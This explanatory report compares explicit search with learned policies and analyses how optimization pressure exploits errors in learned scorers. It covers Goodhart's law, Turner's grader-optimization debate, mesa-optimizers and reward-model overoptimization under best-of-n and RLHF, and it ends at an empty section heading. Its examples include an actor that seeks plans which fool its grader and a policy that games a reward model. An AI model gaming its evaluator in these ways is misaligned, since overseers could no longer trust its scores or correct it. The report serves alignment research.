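# Explicit search and learned policies: how hard each pushes on an AI system's learned objectives

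## What search and learned policies are, and why the difference matters

Explicit search and learned policies are two ways for an AI system to choose what to do. In explicit search, the system generates options when it needs to act, scores them and chooses the one with the highest score. A learned policy, also called an amortized policy, is a trained function, usually a neural network, that maps a situation directly to an action. AI safety researchers care about the difference because a scoring rule rarely captures exactly what its designers want, and a system that searches hard for the highest score may find the option that the rule overrates most.

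Driving across town can be done by search or by a learned policy. For each request, a phone's route planner uses a map and a rule for rating roads to compare routes, then returns the one with the best rating. A driver who has made the trip for years doesn't compare routes, because the familiar view at each corner brings up the right turn. *The interaction of study sequence presentation mode and response assignment* summarizes navigation studies in animals and people that point to separate brain systems, one that includes the hippocampus and directs the exploration of new ground, and another that includes the caudate nucleus and retrieves the sequence of turns on a known route.

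*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a large-scale planner of this kind. Its road network has about 200 million states. Each state is a road segment, and each move is a turn from one segment to the next. Google's researchers used users' recorded trips to train a function that gives every turn a reward based on features such as predicted travel time, distance, surface and road type. The system can compute these rewards once and store them, and a fast graph search then finds the highest-reward path for each request.

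A network trained to choose the next turn directly would have needed more computation here, because it would have to run at every step of the route for every request. It would also need the destination as an input, since the right turn depends on where the driver is going. The unpleasantness of a gravel road doesn't depend on the destination, so with S segments and A possible moves from each, a table of rewards needs on the order of S × A entries, while a table of policies needs S² × A.

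### The two formulas

Let *x* be the situation, *y* a possible output, and *R(y; x)* the score that the system gives to *y* in that situation. Explicit search computes, afresh for each *x*,

$$y_{\text{search}}(x)=\arg\max_{y\in A(x)} R(y;x)$$

Here *A(x)* is the set of alternatives the system considers, and "arg max" means the member of that set with the highest score. Extra computation when the system is used can enlarge *A(x)*, or it can make the estimate *R* more accurate, for instance by playing out more trial games from a position.

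With an amortized policy, the optimization happens earlier and over something else. Training chooses the parameters φ of a network *f*:

$$\hat\phi=\arg\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim D}\big[L\big(y^*,f_\phi(x)\big)\big]$$

*D* is a dataset of situations paired with good outputs *y\**, *L* is a loss that grows as the network's answer departs from the good one, and 𝔼 is the average over the dataset. Once training has fixed the parameters, the system just evaluates the network:

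$$y_{\text{policy}}(x)=f_{\hat\phi}(x)$$

Millidge (2022) brought this distinction into AI safety debates with *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a blog post that borrowed it from Bayesian statistics to make predictions about safety. The post uses "direct optimization" for what this report calls "explicit search". Its formulas confused several readers. They came from variational inference, a technique for approximating probability distributions, although the post's main examples were planners. They used θ for outputs, while most people in machine learning expect it to mean network parameters, and the training formula minimized over φ but had θ on its left-hand side. An early version also took the arg max of a loss, which should be minimized. The formulas above follow a commenter's proposed correction, in which search returns an output and training returns parameters.

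Amortizing computation means spreading it over many problems. In an example from *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022), a trained network took 0.4 milliseconds to produce answers to a batch of 1,024 statistical problems about images of handwritten digits, while a standard optimizer needed about 8 seconds to match them.

Amos also separates two ways of training such a network, and the separation matters for safety. The formula above is the regression kind, in which the network imitates solved examples. The alternative needs no solved examples and trains the network to score well:

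$$\hat\phi=\arg\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[R\big(f_\phi(x);x\big)\big]$$

A policy trained this way doesn't use *R* once deployed, but training has already fitted it to *R*, mistakes included. An amortized policy can therefore carry the scorer's errors. A policy that imitates careful people is also amortized, but deploying it can be very different from deploying one trained toward a high score.

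### Hybrids, and the vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, has an older pair of terms for roughly the same contrast. A model-based method predicts what would follow from an action and plans with those predictions. A model-free method learns a policy, or a function that estimates how good each action is, without such a model. Millidge maps explicit search onto the model-based side and amortized policies onto the model-free side. The fit is good but loose, because some model-based methods do no search once trained. Amos describes several that use a learned model of the environment only to train a policy, which afterwards runs as a plain network.

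An arg max in a system's formula is weak evidence that the system searches. A commenter on *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a forum summary of Millidge's post, correctly noted that a language model set to emit its most likely next token also takes an arg max. The difference between search and a learned policy depends on how much the system generates and compares options when it is used. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) shows one trained function used both ways. The function estimates the value of each action in a puzzle or planning problem. The system can take the top-rated action at every step, which makes it a policy for practical purposes, or it can use the estimates to guide a search through many possible sequences of actions.

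Most systems that search combine it with learned policies. Game programs such as AlphaGo use a trained policy to suggest promising moves to a tree search, and a trained value function to judge positions without playing them out. Search can also produce training data for a policy. Amos calls a network "semi-amortized" if it still uses the objective when it runs, typically over several rounds of improvement, and "fully amortized" if it never does.

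*FUSE* (2026) measures the trade-off in a robot task where the system chooses what to sense next in order to find the part of an object that serves a given function.

| Method | Success over 100 episodes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit planning at every step | 70% | 10.17 hours |
| Amortized planner | 66% | 3.95 hours |
| Hybrid: amortized by default, planning when uncertain | 72% | 7.62 hours |

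With 100 episodes, gaps of a few percentage points in success rate could easily be due to chance. The differences in time are less likely to be, and they explain why engineers keep building hybrids.

Search can do worse than a learned policy. *LePlanner* (2026) compared an amortized controller with a planner that samples action sequences, keeps the best ones and samples again around them. The amortized controller succeeded more often in every environment where the two ran under the same protocol. On a task called PushT, the planner succeeded 90% of the time when it carried out five chunks of actions before replanning, but only 34% of the time when it replanned after each chunk, perhaps because successive plans conflicted.

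### Two meanings of "learned objective"

A learned objective is a scoring function that a system acquires through training, and the phrase covers two quite different things.

Engineers can attach a separate scorer to a system, such as the reward function in Google Maps. This scorer sits outside the search, and its builders can look up the reward for any turn and check whether people like the highly rated routes.

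The other is a set of values that forms inside the agent. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an agent that learns to reach doors in training mazes where every door is red. The agent may come to pursue doors or red things, and its training record is the same in both cases. The difference appears only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. Nobody wrote the objective "reach red things", and it can't be looked up in a file.

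The same work uses the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained network that itself searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it represents internally. Training produces both the search and the objective, and the objective may differ from the one the programmers trained the network on.

Good performance does not show that a network is a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well but does no searching, because its designer did that. A network could likewise perform well by following rules that training selected. Telling the difference requires examining the network's internal computation, which is much harder than reading a route planner's source code. Evidence about attached scorers therefore needs care when applied to internal values. An experimenter can plot an attached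 score against the real outcome, but has to infer an internal score and may be wrong that it exists.

### Goodhart's law in its extremal form

The proxy is the quantity used to select a system, and the true goal is what the designers wanted that quantity to measure. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind the law in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, two of which arise from selection alone.

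In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the proxy equals the true goal plus random noise. Picking the option with the highest proxy score favors high noise as well as real merit, so the chosen option is predictably worse than its score suggests. On average, it is still better than an option picked at random.

The extremal form is more worrying. It occurs when selection moves into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The proxy may be a simplification that fits ordinary cases, like a straight line through data that curve only further out. Or the relation itself may change past some threshold, as when a wind gauge reads too low above its design limit and so underestimates the strongest storms. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says that typical outputs avoid the problem, but "optimizing too hard" leaves the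 typical range. It adds that the extremal form is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the behavior changes sharply.

Suppose a route planner's map is accurate except for one farm track, which it lists at motorway speed. This is a value error, a place where the scorer rates something higher or lower than its value under the true goal. Suppose also that one candidate route in a thousand uses the track, and that the false speed gives any such route the top score. Someone who picks a route at random takes the track once in a thousand trips. A planner that draws ten routes at random and keeps the highest-scoring one takes it about 1% of the time. With a thousand routes the figure is 63%, and with five thousand it is over 99%. The map and its tiny average error over ordinary routes don't change, but the optimization pressure grows, meaning that selection on the proxy moves outputs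 further from what the system would have produced without it.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a proxy that equals the true goal plus an error term, and finds that the effect of choosing high-scoring options depends on how common extreme errors are. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is very weak in this model. If the errors have a thicker power-law tail than the goal, so that huge errors are more common than huge values of the goal, then among the highest-scoring options a higher score goes with a worse outcome. A scorer's average accuracy is therefore not enough to tell whether choosing the highest-scoring options is safe.

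When a planner searches for actions that a learned scorer rates highly, the predicted score can improve without better results. *CriticJEPA* (2026) tested a planner on a simulated maze task, using a frozen world model, a network that predicts the results of actions. The planner started from random candidate actions and adjusted them, in up to 90 steps, to lower the predicted distance to a goal. From saved states, the researchers both predicted where each candidate would lead and carried it out. The extra optimization mainly improved the predicted score and did little to improve the actual results. *CriticJEPA* attributes this to value errors that may be small but can vary sharply as the actions change, which the search can exploit to lower its predicted cost.

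Amos warns that a better policy optimizer can exploit a value network's optimistic mistakes and so do worse on the real system. Fully amortized policies can do this too, by fitting the value estimate too closely early in training, but the problem is worse with policies that keep improving their answer against the estimate during use. This supports the worry about search, though the difference from amortized policies is one of degree. Hubinger and colleagues extend the worry to mesa-optimizers, where a search that nobody intended to build could lead a system to extreme actions well outside its intended behavior.

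### Three questions for any system

How exposed a given system is to this problem depends on the answers to three questions:

1. What proposes the options?
2. What scores them?
3. What happens to the true goal as the system searches harder?

In Google Maps, the road network determines the possible routes and a learned reward scores them. This case is unusual because the graph search already finds the highest-reward path. More computation could not find a route with a better score, so the quality of the routes depends on the reward. In a worldwide test on driving trips, the planner's route exactly matched the driver's 49.6% of the time, compared with 42.8% for a hand-designed rule based on travel time and penalties. The drivers' routes are only a proxy for their preferences, since the trips came from people who had navigation switched on and the app's earlier advice had presumably shaped some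 of their routes.

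## A thought experiment: agents that grade their own plans

The route planner in Google Maps can propose only routes in its road network, which limits the damage a wrong reward can do. An agent that plans actions in the world has far more options, and nobody can check beforehand how its scoring rule rates them all. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner used a thought experiment about such an agent to argue against building any AI that aims to have its plans rated highly. Turner wrote the first of several essays on this with Garrett Baker, and other researchers replied with detailed objections.

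### An actor and a grader

Suppose developers want an AI that makes as many diamonds as possible, and they build it from two parts. An actor proposes plans. A grader predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce and gives the plan a rating. Training leaves the actor with one aim, which is to find the plan with the highest rating. Turner calls this design "grader optimization". The case against it has five steps:

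1. The grader makes mistakes, and it rates some plans far above what they would really achieve.
2. The actor aims at the rating. It makes diamonds only when that is the best way to get a high one.
3. If a plan that fools the grader gets a higher rating than every honest plan, the actor prefers the plan that fools the grader.
4. A more capable actor can consider more plans and understands the grader better, so it is more likely to find such a plan.
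5. People can't build a grader that rates every possible plan well enough to hold out against a very capable actor.

The actor ends up working against the grader, although nobody gave it a hostile goal. To see when this happens, let *V(p)* be the true value of plan *p* and *e(p)* the grader's error, so that the rating is *R(p) = V(p) + e(p)*. The actor prefers a fooling plan *q* to an honest plan *p* whenever

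$$e(q)-e(p) > V(p)-V(q)$$

The right-hand side is at most the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes. If the grader is accurate about honest plans but overrates one plan by more than that gap, any search that reaches that plan will choose it, however bad its outcome.

Suppose an agent has ten possible actions at each of twenty steps, which gives it 10²⁰ possible plans. If only one plan in a billion fools the grader, 100 billion plans still do.

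This is an extreme case of the optimizer's curse, the overrating of top-scoring options described by the regressional form of Goodhart's law. The usual remedy is to discount very high ratings according to how unreliable they are. Turner replies that the discount depends on an estimate of how wrong the ratings can be, and that a wide enough search will also find cases where this estimate is wrong.

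The argument applies even if the grader is a purely mathematical function, such as the rating Albert Einstein would give a plan after long thought, so it does not depend on the AI tampering with a physical device. It is not an objection to using a grader during training to decide which behavior to reward. Turner also accepts that a grader can be safe if it gives full marks to one plan that the developers wrote themselves and zero to everything else, because no other plan can trick it into giving a high score. The problem arises when people want good plans that they couldn't have specified.

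A simpler goal doesn't seem to help. Turner expects a very capable actor to defeat a grader for petting dogs or planting flowers, just as it would defeat one for human values. Turner takes this as a sign that the problem is the design rather than the complexity of the goal.

The actor prefers the top rating by definition, but the claims about graders are empirical. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even for a grader somewhat smarter than the actor. No experiment supports those figures. Researchers can still get relevant evidence from existing systems by measuring how soon a stronger search finds outputs that a particular scorer overrates, and whether there are scorers for which the search can find no such outputs.

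### The two children

Turner explains the alternative with a story about a mother who wants her child to work hard at school and behave well. She can give the child either of two motives.

"Evaluation-child" cares about making plans that his mother would rate as hard-working and well-behaved. He runs each plan through a mental model of her judgment and picks the one with the highest rating. While he is young this works, because the easiest way to get a good rating is to do his homework. As he learns more about her, he notices a flaw in her judgment. She has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly gives slightly better ratings to plans that involve time near the gym, so he starts spending time there. When he is far cleverer than his mother, he studies her judgment as a procedure and finds an absurd input, perhaps meaningless marks on a blackboard combined with a tilt of the head, for which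 his model of her returns ten million instead of the usual eight or nine, and from then on his plans have nothing to do with school.

Turner's "value-child" cares about working hard. One morning his friends are talking about a video game, and he predicts that if he stays he will daydream through mathematics. He doesn't want that, so he goes to ask a classmate about a homework problem. He has compared possible futures and acted on the comparison, which is a kind of planning. But he has not searched for the plan that would produce the strongest possible feeling of "this is hard work", and he has no reason to.

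Turner concludes from this that values which steer thinking don't need to be robust to every possible plan. On this account, a value is a large collection of small influences on decisions. Someone who likes candy has thousands of them, such as a tendency to plan a detour when hungry and near a shop, and would still like candy if a few were removed. But when an actor maximizes a grader's ratings, one badly overrated plan is enough to ruin the outcome.

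Turner adds that an agent that can think about its own thinking will avoid plans that would fool it. If it wants diamonds, it can predict that an unrestricted search for impressive-looking plans would lead it to deceive itself and get fewer diamonds, so it searches differently. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard*, Turner's follow-up, calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

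The contrast is less sharp in Turner's own code sketch of a value-based agent. The program starts with an empty plan, samples five changes at a time, predicts what each would lead to and accepts a change if the agent's diamond value responds more strongly to the predicted result. This is still explicit search with a learned objective, but it differs from the actor and grader in how few alternatives it considers, where they come from and when it stops. Experiments can test whether those differences are enough to keep a search away from a scorer's errors.

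### Has the conflict gone, or only moved?

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argued that Turner had only hidden the conflict. The programmer wants diamonds as the programmer defines them. An AI with a grader pursues diamonds as the grader defines them, while an AI with an internal value pursues diamonds as the AI itself understands them. Either definition can differ from the programmer's, and a capable planner may find the case where they differ most. With an internal value, no part of the AI is trying to trick another part, and the AI thinks it has found a clever way to make diamonds, but the programmer still gets something that isn't a diamond.

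Byrnes also thought the objection to graders applied only to simple ones that never update, can't mark a plan down for looking suspicious, and face an enormous space of options. A grader could instead consist of a billion stored patterns, each with its own grade, and would survive losing a few of them, just as the love of candy does.

After a conversation with Byrnes, Turner attributed the disagreement to unclear writing and narrowed "grader optimization" to cases where the actor optimizes mainly or only the grader's output. A person who thinks of five ways to spend a day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun uses a grading step but is not a grader optimizer. The narrower definition still covers many real systems, such as a program that returns whichever candidate a trained network scores highest. That program optimizes only the score, and what it "cares about" doesn't affect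 which candidate it returns.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that Turner's story assumes the mother gives her child the right value. She might instead produce an "almost-value-child" who values difficult challenges, signs up for harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. In the diamond case, a trainer could mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the agent for it. The agent would then come to value pictures of diamonds and use its planning ability to pursue them. Shah argued that a fair comparison of the designs has to weigh the risk of a fooled grader against the risk of instilling the wrong value, and that it isn't obvious which is smaller.

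Shah doubted that considering only two or three plans makes an agent safe, since some non-random process must have selected those plans. Shah also rejected the premise that every grader must fail. A grader doesn't have to be right about everything if the actor can't find its mistakes, and the grader could examine all the reasoning that led to a plan as well as the plan itself.

In a separate discussion, two commenters debated whether a value-based agent would look for its own errors. They imagined "liemonds", fake diamonds that the agent's concept of a diamond wrongly includes. One commenter argued that ordinary planning would find them. In a typical design, a tree search proposes futures and a value network scores them, so the search always looks for abnormally high scores, whether or not they are mistakes. New circumstances after training would create loopholes that nobody had corrected.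 The other replied that training had rewarded thoughts about making diamonds but never thoughts about loopholes in the concept of a diamond. Such an agent could apply its effort in many directions, most of them unrelated to the loopholes.

These two descriptions may fit different kinds of system. A tree search with a fixed scoring network favors high-scoring plans whether or not their scores are accurate. An agent that also chooses what to think about might prefer plans whose high scores are accurate, if training produced that preference. Turner's reassurance applies only to the second kind, and it depends on an empirical claim about what training produces.

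### Competition from agents that maximize

Wei Dai, a longtime participant in debates about AI risk, raised the problem of competition. If one developer builds an AI that tries to find the highest-scoring plan and another builds one that doesn't, the second AI will lose a fair contest, such as competing in business from an equal start. Developers who adopt safety methods that require giving up maximization would then be at a disadvantage.

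Turner replied that this is backwards. An agent that considers every plan must consider the plans most likely to mislead it, and must spend effort defending its scoring rule against its own search. An agent that excludes those plans from its search avoids both the effort of considering them and the effort of defending against them. Charles Foster, a commenter on the first essay, made a related point. A program that tries every plan predicts the results of each one, but not the results of choosing plans in this way. An agent that also predicted the latter would expect the method to return a plan that fools its grader, and would stop using it.

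Dai was only partly persuaded, because an agent that closes off part of the space still maximizes over the rest, which may include a deceptive plan. Dai added that people consider few plans and still fall for scams, cults and strange ideologies. Turner answered that these mostly involve other people working to deceive the victim. Dai thought that many bad ideologies came from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions, and that an AI able to do as much as a whole society might have to search as much as a whole society does. At the invented rate of one fooling plan in a billion, an agent that looks at three random plans per decision would meet about 3,000 fooling plans over a trillion decisions. Turner conceded that dangerous ideas might be more common than the essays had assumed.

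Another commenter argued that useful planners will not take the strict maximum anyway, because forecasts of the distant future are so uncertain that the top-rated plan would mostly reflect noise. They would use a softer rule that picks each option with a probability that rises with its score:

$$P(p)\propto e^{R(p)/T}$$

Here *T* sets how much randomness remains. Dai pointed out that the softer rule changes little when the scores are far apart. With *T* = 1 and two options 20 points apart, the rule picks the lower-scoring one about once in 485 million tries.

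A better-motivated version of the softer rule takes into account how likely the system was to propose the plan in the first place. Suppose the agent has a model *p₀* of plausible plans, and it maximizes the expected rating minus a penalty *β* for departing from that model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The best distribution over plans is then

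$$q(p)\propto p_0(p)\,e^{R(p)/\beta}$$

A plan that the model proposes a billion times less often than an ordinary one needs a rating about 20.7*β* higher to be equally likely under *q*. This requirement protects well against moderate grading errors, but unless *β* is very large, it does almost nothing against a grader that returns ten million when the normal range ends at ten. The protection therefore depends on the size of the largest errors within reach, which a developer can learn only by looking for such errors.

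Whether maximizers win in practice is an empirical question and probably varies by task. More search should give better results when the score is exact, and Dai's worry then applies in full. But Turner is right that if the score is a rough estimate, some of the extra search can be wasted or counterproductive, as it was for the planner in *CriticJEPA*.

### Value fragility and very intense optimization

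The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized an older idea behind these disputes, that a small mistake in an AI's values could lead to the loss of nearly everything people care about. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has tried to state it precisely. He considers two agents whose values differ slightly, even after each has reflected on what it really wants. Value fragility is the claim that if very intense optimization for one agent's values produces the future, we should expect that future to be worth little by the other's.

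The claim applies only if something has already pushed the world extremely hard toward one set of values, and it leaves open whether anything will. Carlsmith treats it as a separate claim that real agents will push that hard, and doubts several assumptions that often come with it. An AI need not want ever more resources, since it might get 99% of what it wants from a small amount. It might care about rules of conduct as well as outcomes, or care to some degree about what others want, which would remove much of the problem.

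Carlsmith notes that the usual example, an AI that fills the universe with paperclips, makes fragility look easier to show than it is, because paperclips are so far from human values that even mild pursuit of them produces little that people care about. An AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has a slightly odd idea of each is a better test. In ordinary situations it would behave much like an AI with the right ideas, and only strong optimization would find the situations where the two behave differently. Carlsmith leaves open how strong the optimization would have to be.

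The kind of error matters as much as the strength of the optimization. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that a proxy which is close to the true goal everywhere is safe to maximize. If |*R(p)* − *V(p)*| ≤ ε for every plan, then the plan *p\** with the highest rating satisfies

$$V(p^*)\ \ge\ \max_p V(p)-2\epsilon$$

At worst, the proxy overrates the chosen plan by ε and underrates the best one by ε. Fragility therefore requires a proxy that is badly wrong somewhere, as the route planner's map was about the farm track. The inequality holds mathematically, but researchers need to test whether trained scorers keep their errors small on the unusual outputs that a search reaches.

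### Millidge's predictions

If harm depends on how hard a system optimizes, it matters which systems optimize hard. Beren Millidge made several predictions about this in a 2022 post on search and amortization.

Millidge argued that a planner with enough computation can depart arbitrarily far from anything it has done before. For example, a chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computing time to play moves nobody has seen. An amortized agent relies on its network to generalize, and current networks don't do so reliably very far from their training data, so Millidge expected its behavior to stay close to what that data contained.

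Extra computation should then let a planner search further, but let an amortized system model its data more accurately. If the data make unsafe behavior very unlikely, a better model of the data should be safer, and the main remaining risk is that the network generalizes wrongly. Relying on the data also limits what an amortized system can do. If asked for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves AI alignment, a model of present-day text can at best produce a good imitation of what people today would guess such a book would contain.

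Millidge expected advanced AI to be a hybrid that uses mostly amortized policies and some search, mainly because running a trained policy takes much less compute than search. People seem to work this way too, relying on habit most of the time and planning when a problem is new and important. On this view, the choices of training data and reward both matter for safety, and sudden jumps in ability are less likely. Millidge was openly uncertain about the forecast.

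One commenter accepted that systems in 2022 were mostly amortized but thought this gave little comfort, because developers would make them more search-like for the sake of usefulness, which is also why they want advanced AI. Another expected people to build planners around language models, as hobbyists were already doing with programs that call a model in a loop. Both are forecasts about what developers will choose, so they can be compared with what developers have done since 2022.

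Other objections concerned what goes on inside a network. Millidge thought that a fixed number of layers, without loops or branching, would make powerful search difficult within one forward pass, though search might develop across many passes as a language model reads back its own text. A critic replied that nobody knows what architecture search requires, and that a large feed-forward network might do some search. Language models imitate people who plan, so they could be planning too. A third commenter objected that learned rules of thumb could produce the same behavior, much as the bottle cap in Hubinger and colleagues' example holds water in without optimizing for that result. Researchers have since examined networks that play chess, solve Sokoban puzzles and write rhymes to find out whether they search or plan internally.

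The most serious objection is that modeling a distribution is not inherently safe. Almost any task, including taking over a company, can be described as predicting the right data, so the danger depends on where the data comes from. In reinforcement learning, developers use much of their computation to let the agent try things, and a commenter noted that an agent that explores widely enough will find the same unwanted solutions a planner would. The policy then learns them, and cleaning up its training data could be as hard as keeping a planner away from bad plans. Millidge's reassurance therefore applies mainly to networks that imitate careful people.

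Another reader questioned whether anyone can predict how an amortized system will behave outside its training data. Researchers can forecast quite well how a network's error will decrease as the network gets larger, if the data resembles its training data. Those forecasts don't automatically apply to other situations, because nobody has a list of all the ones the system might meet.

One commenter suggested comparing explicit search and learned policies directly, using a single trained reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers. Developers can use the reward model to train the language model, which then answers in one attempt, or they can leave the language model as it is, generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. Both methods use the same scorer, with the same mistakes, so an experimenter can increase the optimization in each and see how the quality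 of the answers changes.

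## Best-of-n sampling against a learned reward

Developers often want a language model to give more helpful answers, though no formula defines helpfulness. They usually show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choices. The reward model gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *R(x, y)*. Under the usual assumption, the probability that a person prefers *y₁* to *y₂* is

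$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2))}}$$

Best-of-n sampling is an explicit search that samples *n* answers from the language model and returns the one the reward model scores highest. A larger *n* pushes harder on the reward model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead uses the reward model to train the language model into an amortized policy.

### KL divergence as a measure of pressure

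Comparing the two methods requires a measure of optimization pressure, and researchers usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy *π* and the original policy *π₀*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The divergence is in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as *π* assigns more probability to answers that are rare under *π₀*.

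For best-of-n, the divergence follows from a short calculation. Let *u* be the fraction of the original model's answers that score below the chosen one. For a single random answer, *u* is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of *n* answers, its density is *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives about 1.84 nats for *n* = 16 and 5.93 nats for *n* = 1,024. Pressure grows slowly with *n*, so reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion samples.

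The calculation assumes that no two answers tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, by Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, proves that the formula is in general an upper bound. For example, if a model has only one possible answer, its divergence stays at zero for every *n*.

KL divergence averages over answers, so it can be small even when the probability of a rare answer changes a lot. Best-of-n also has a stricter limit, because it can only return one of its *n* samples and so makes any answer at most *n* times as likely as before. If the original model writes a particular dangerous answer once in a million attempts, best-of-1,000 returns it at most once in a thousand, however much the reward model overrates it.

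### Which errors make more search harmful

Let *V* be an answer's true value and *X* the reward model's error, so that *R* = *V* + *X*. Suppose *V* and *X* are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. Half of any high score is then real on average. If *mₙ* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, the chosen answer has an expected true value of

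$$\mathbb{E}[V]=\frac{m_n}{\sqrt2}$$

in standard deviations of *V*. That is about 1.25 for *n* = 16 and 2.29 for *n* = 1,000. The scores themselves average 2.50 and 4.58, so the reward model's overestimate grows, but so does the quality of the answers. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

Now suppose the reward model is exactly right about 999 answers in 1,000. It overrates the remaining one by at least 100, and the size of this error follows a power law and doesn't depend on the answer's quality. Once the samples include an overrated answer, the search picks an overrated answer, whose expected true value is zero.

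| Answers sampled | Expected true value, normal errors | Expected true value, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 5,000 | 2.60 | 0.02 |

The second reward model is better on nearly every answer and gives better results up to 100 samples, but it is almost useless at 5,000 samples.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of both results for a system that accepts only answers scoring above a threshold. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. If the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true value back to that of an unselected answer. If the errors are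 also independent but their tail is light enough, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound as the threshold rises.

A harder search does harm only with certain kinds of error. Independent errors can cancel the benefit of selection, but they can't push the result below the original average, because when two answers have the same error, the better one is always at least as likely to win.

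Errors that depend on true value can do more damage. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true value is normally distributed and the proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers. For answers within one standard deviation of the average, the proxy adds normal noise with twice the spread of true value. The error averages zero at every level of quality, and its tail is light. Even so, the highest scores go to mediocre answers with large positive noise, and the gain in true value shrinks to zero as n grows. If the error rises with features that people dislike, such as padding, true value can fall below its starting point.

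### The curves for search and for training

Measuring this effect precisely takes far more human judgments than researchers can usually afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on nine-tenths of the labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score.

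In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha_b-\beta_b\,d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_r-\beta_r\log d)$$

Here *α* describes the early improvement and *β* the effect that eventually reverses it. The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = *α_b*/(2*β_b*) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times its peak distance, or 7.4 times the divergence at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

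Larger proxy models had a smaller *β* and a higher peak gold score. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Independent normal errors can't explain a falling gold score, so Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

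### Does search press harder than training?

Best-of-n peaked and then declined at a much smaller KL divergence than reinforcement learning did, which makes it look more aggressive. But Gao and colleagues warned against using KL divergence to compare methods, because reinforcement learning can change a policy in ways that increase the divergence without affecting the reward, such as altering its phrasing.

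A mathematical limit from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, helps explain the difference. If true values are normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*, no policy with divergence *K* can raise the expected true value by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

At the divergence of best-of-16, the limit on the gain is 1.92 standard deviations, and best-of-16 with a perfect scorer gains 1.77. For best-of-1,024, the limit is 3.44 and the gain is 3.25. Best-of-n therefore gains nearly as much as its divergence allows, so reinforcement learning can do only slightly better at the same divergence and could do much worse.

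When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a somewhat larger gap between the two scores but later reached a higher gold score than best-of-n. On this evidence, search doesn't exploit a reward model's errors more than training does for the same gain in proxy score.

The divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of the number of samples, whereas under reinforcement learning without a KL penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. A developer who keeps training can therefore apply more pressure than best-of-n could with any feasible number of samples. This supports the objection, raised against Beren Millidge's predictions, that an amortized policy is reassuring mainly when it imitates careful people.

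The comparison has limits. Gao and colleagues used one reinforcement learning algorithm with mostly default settings. Their gold model was itself a reward model, so the experiment left out any gap between what labelers choose and what people want. Best-of-n is also a weak form of search, because it only selects among complete answers the model has already written. A search that scores partial answers and builds on the best ones can reach outputs the model would almost never produce in one attempt.

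### How much pressure a reward model can bear

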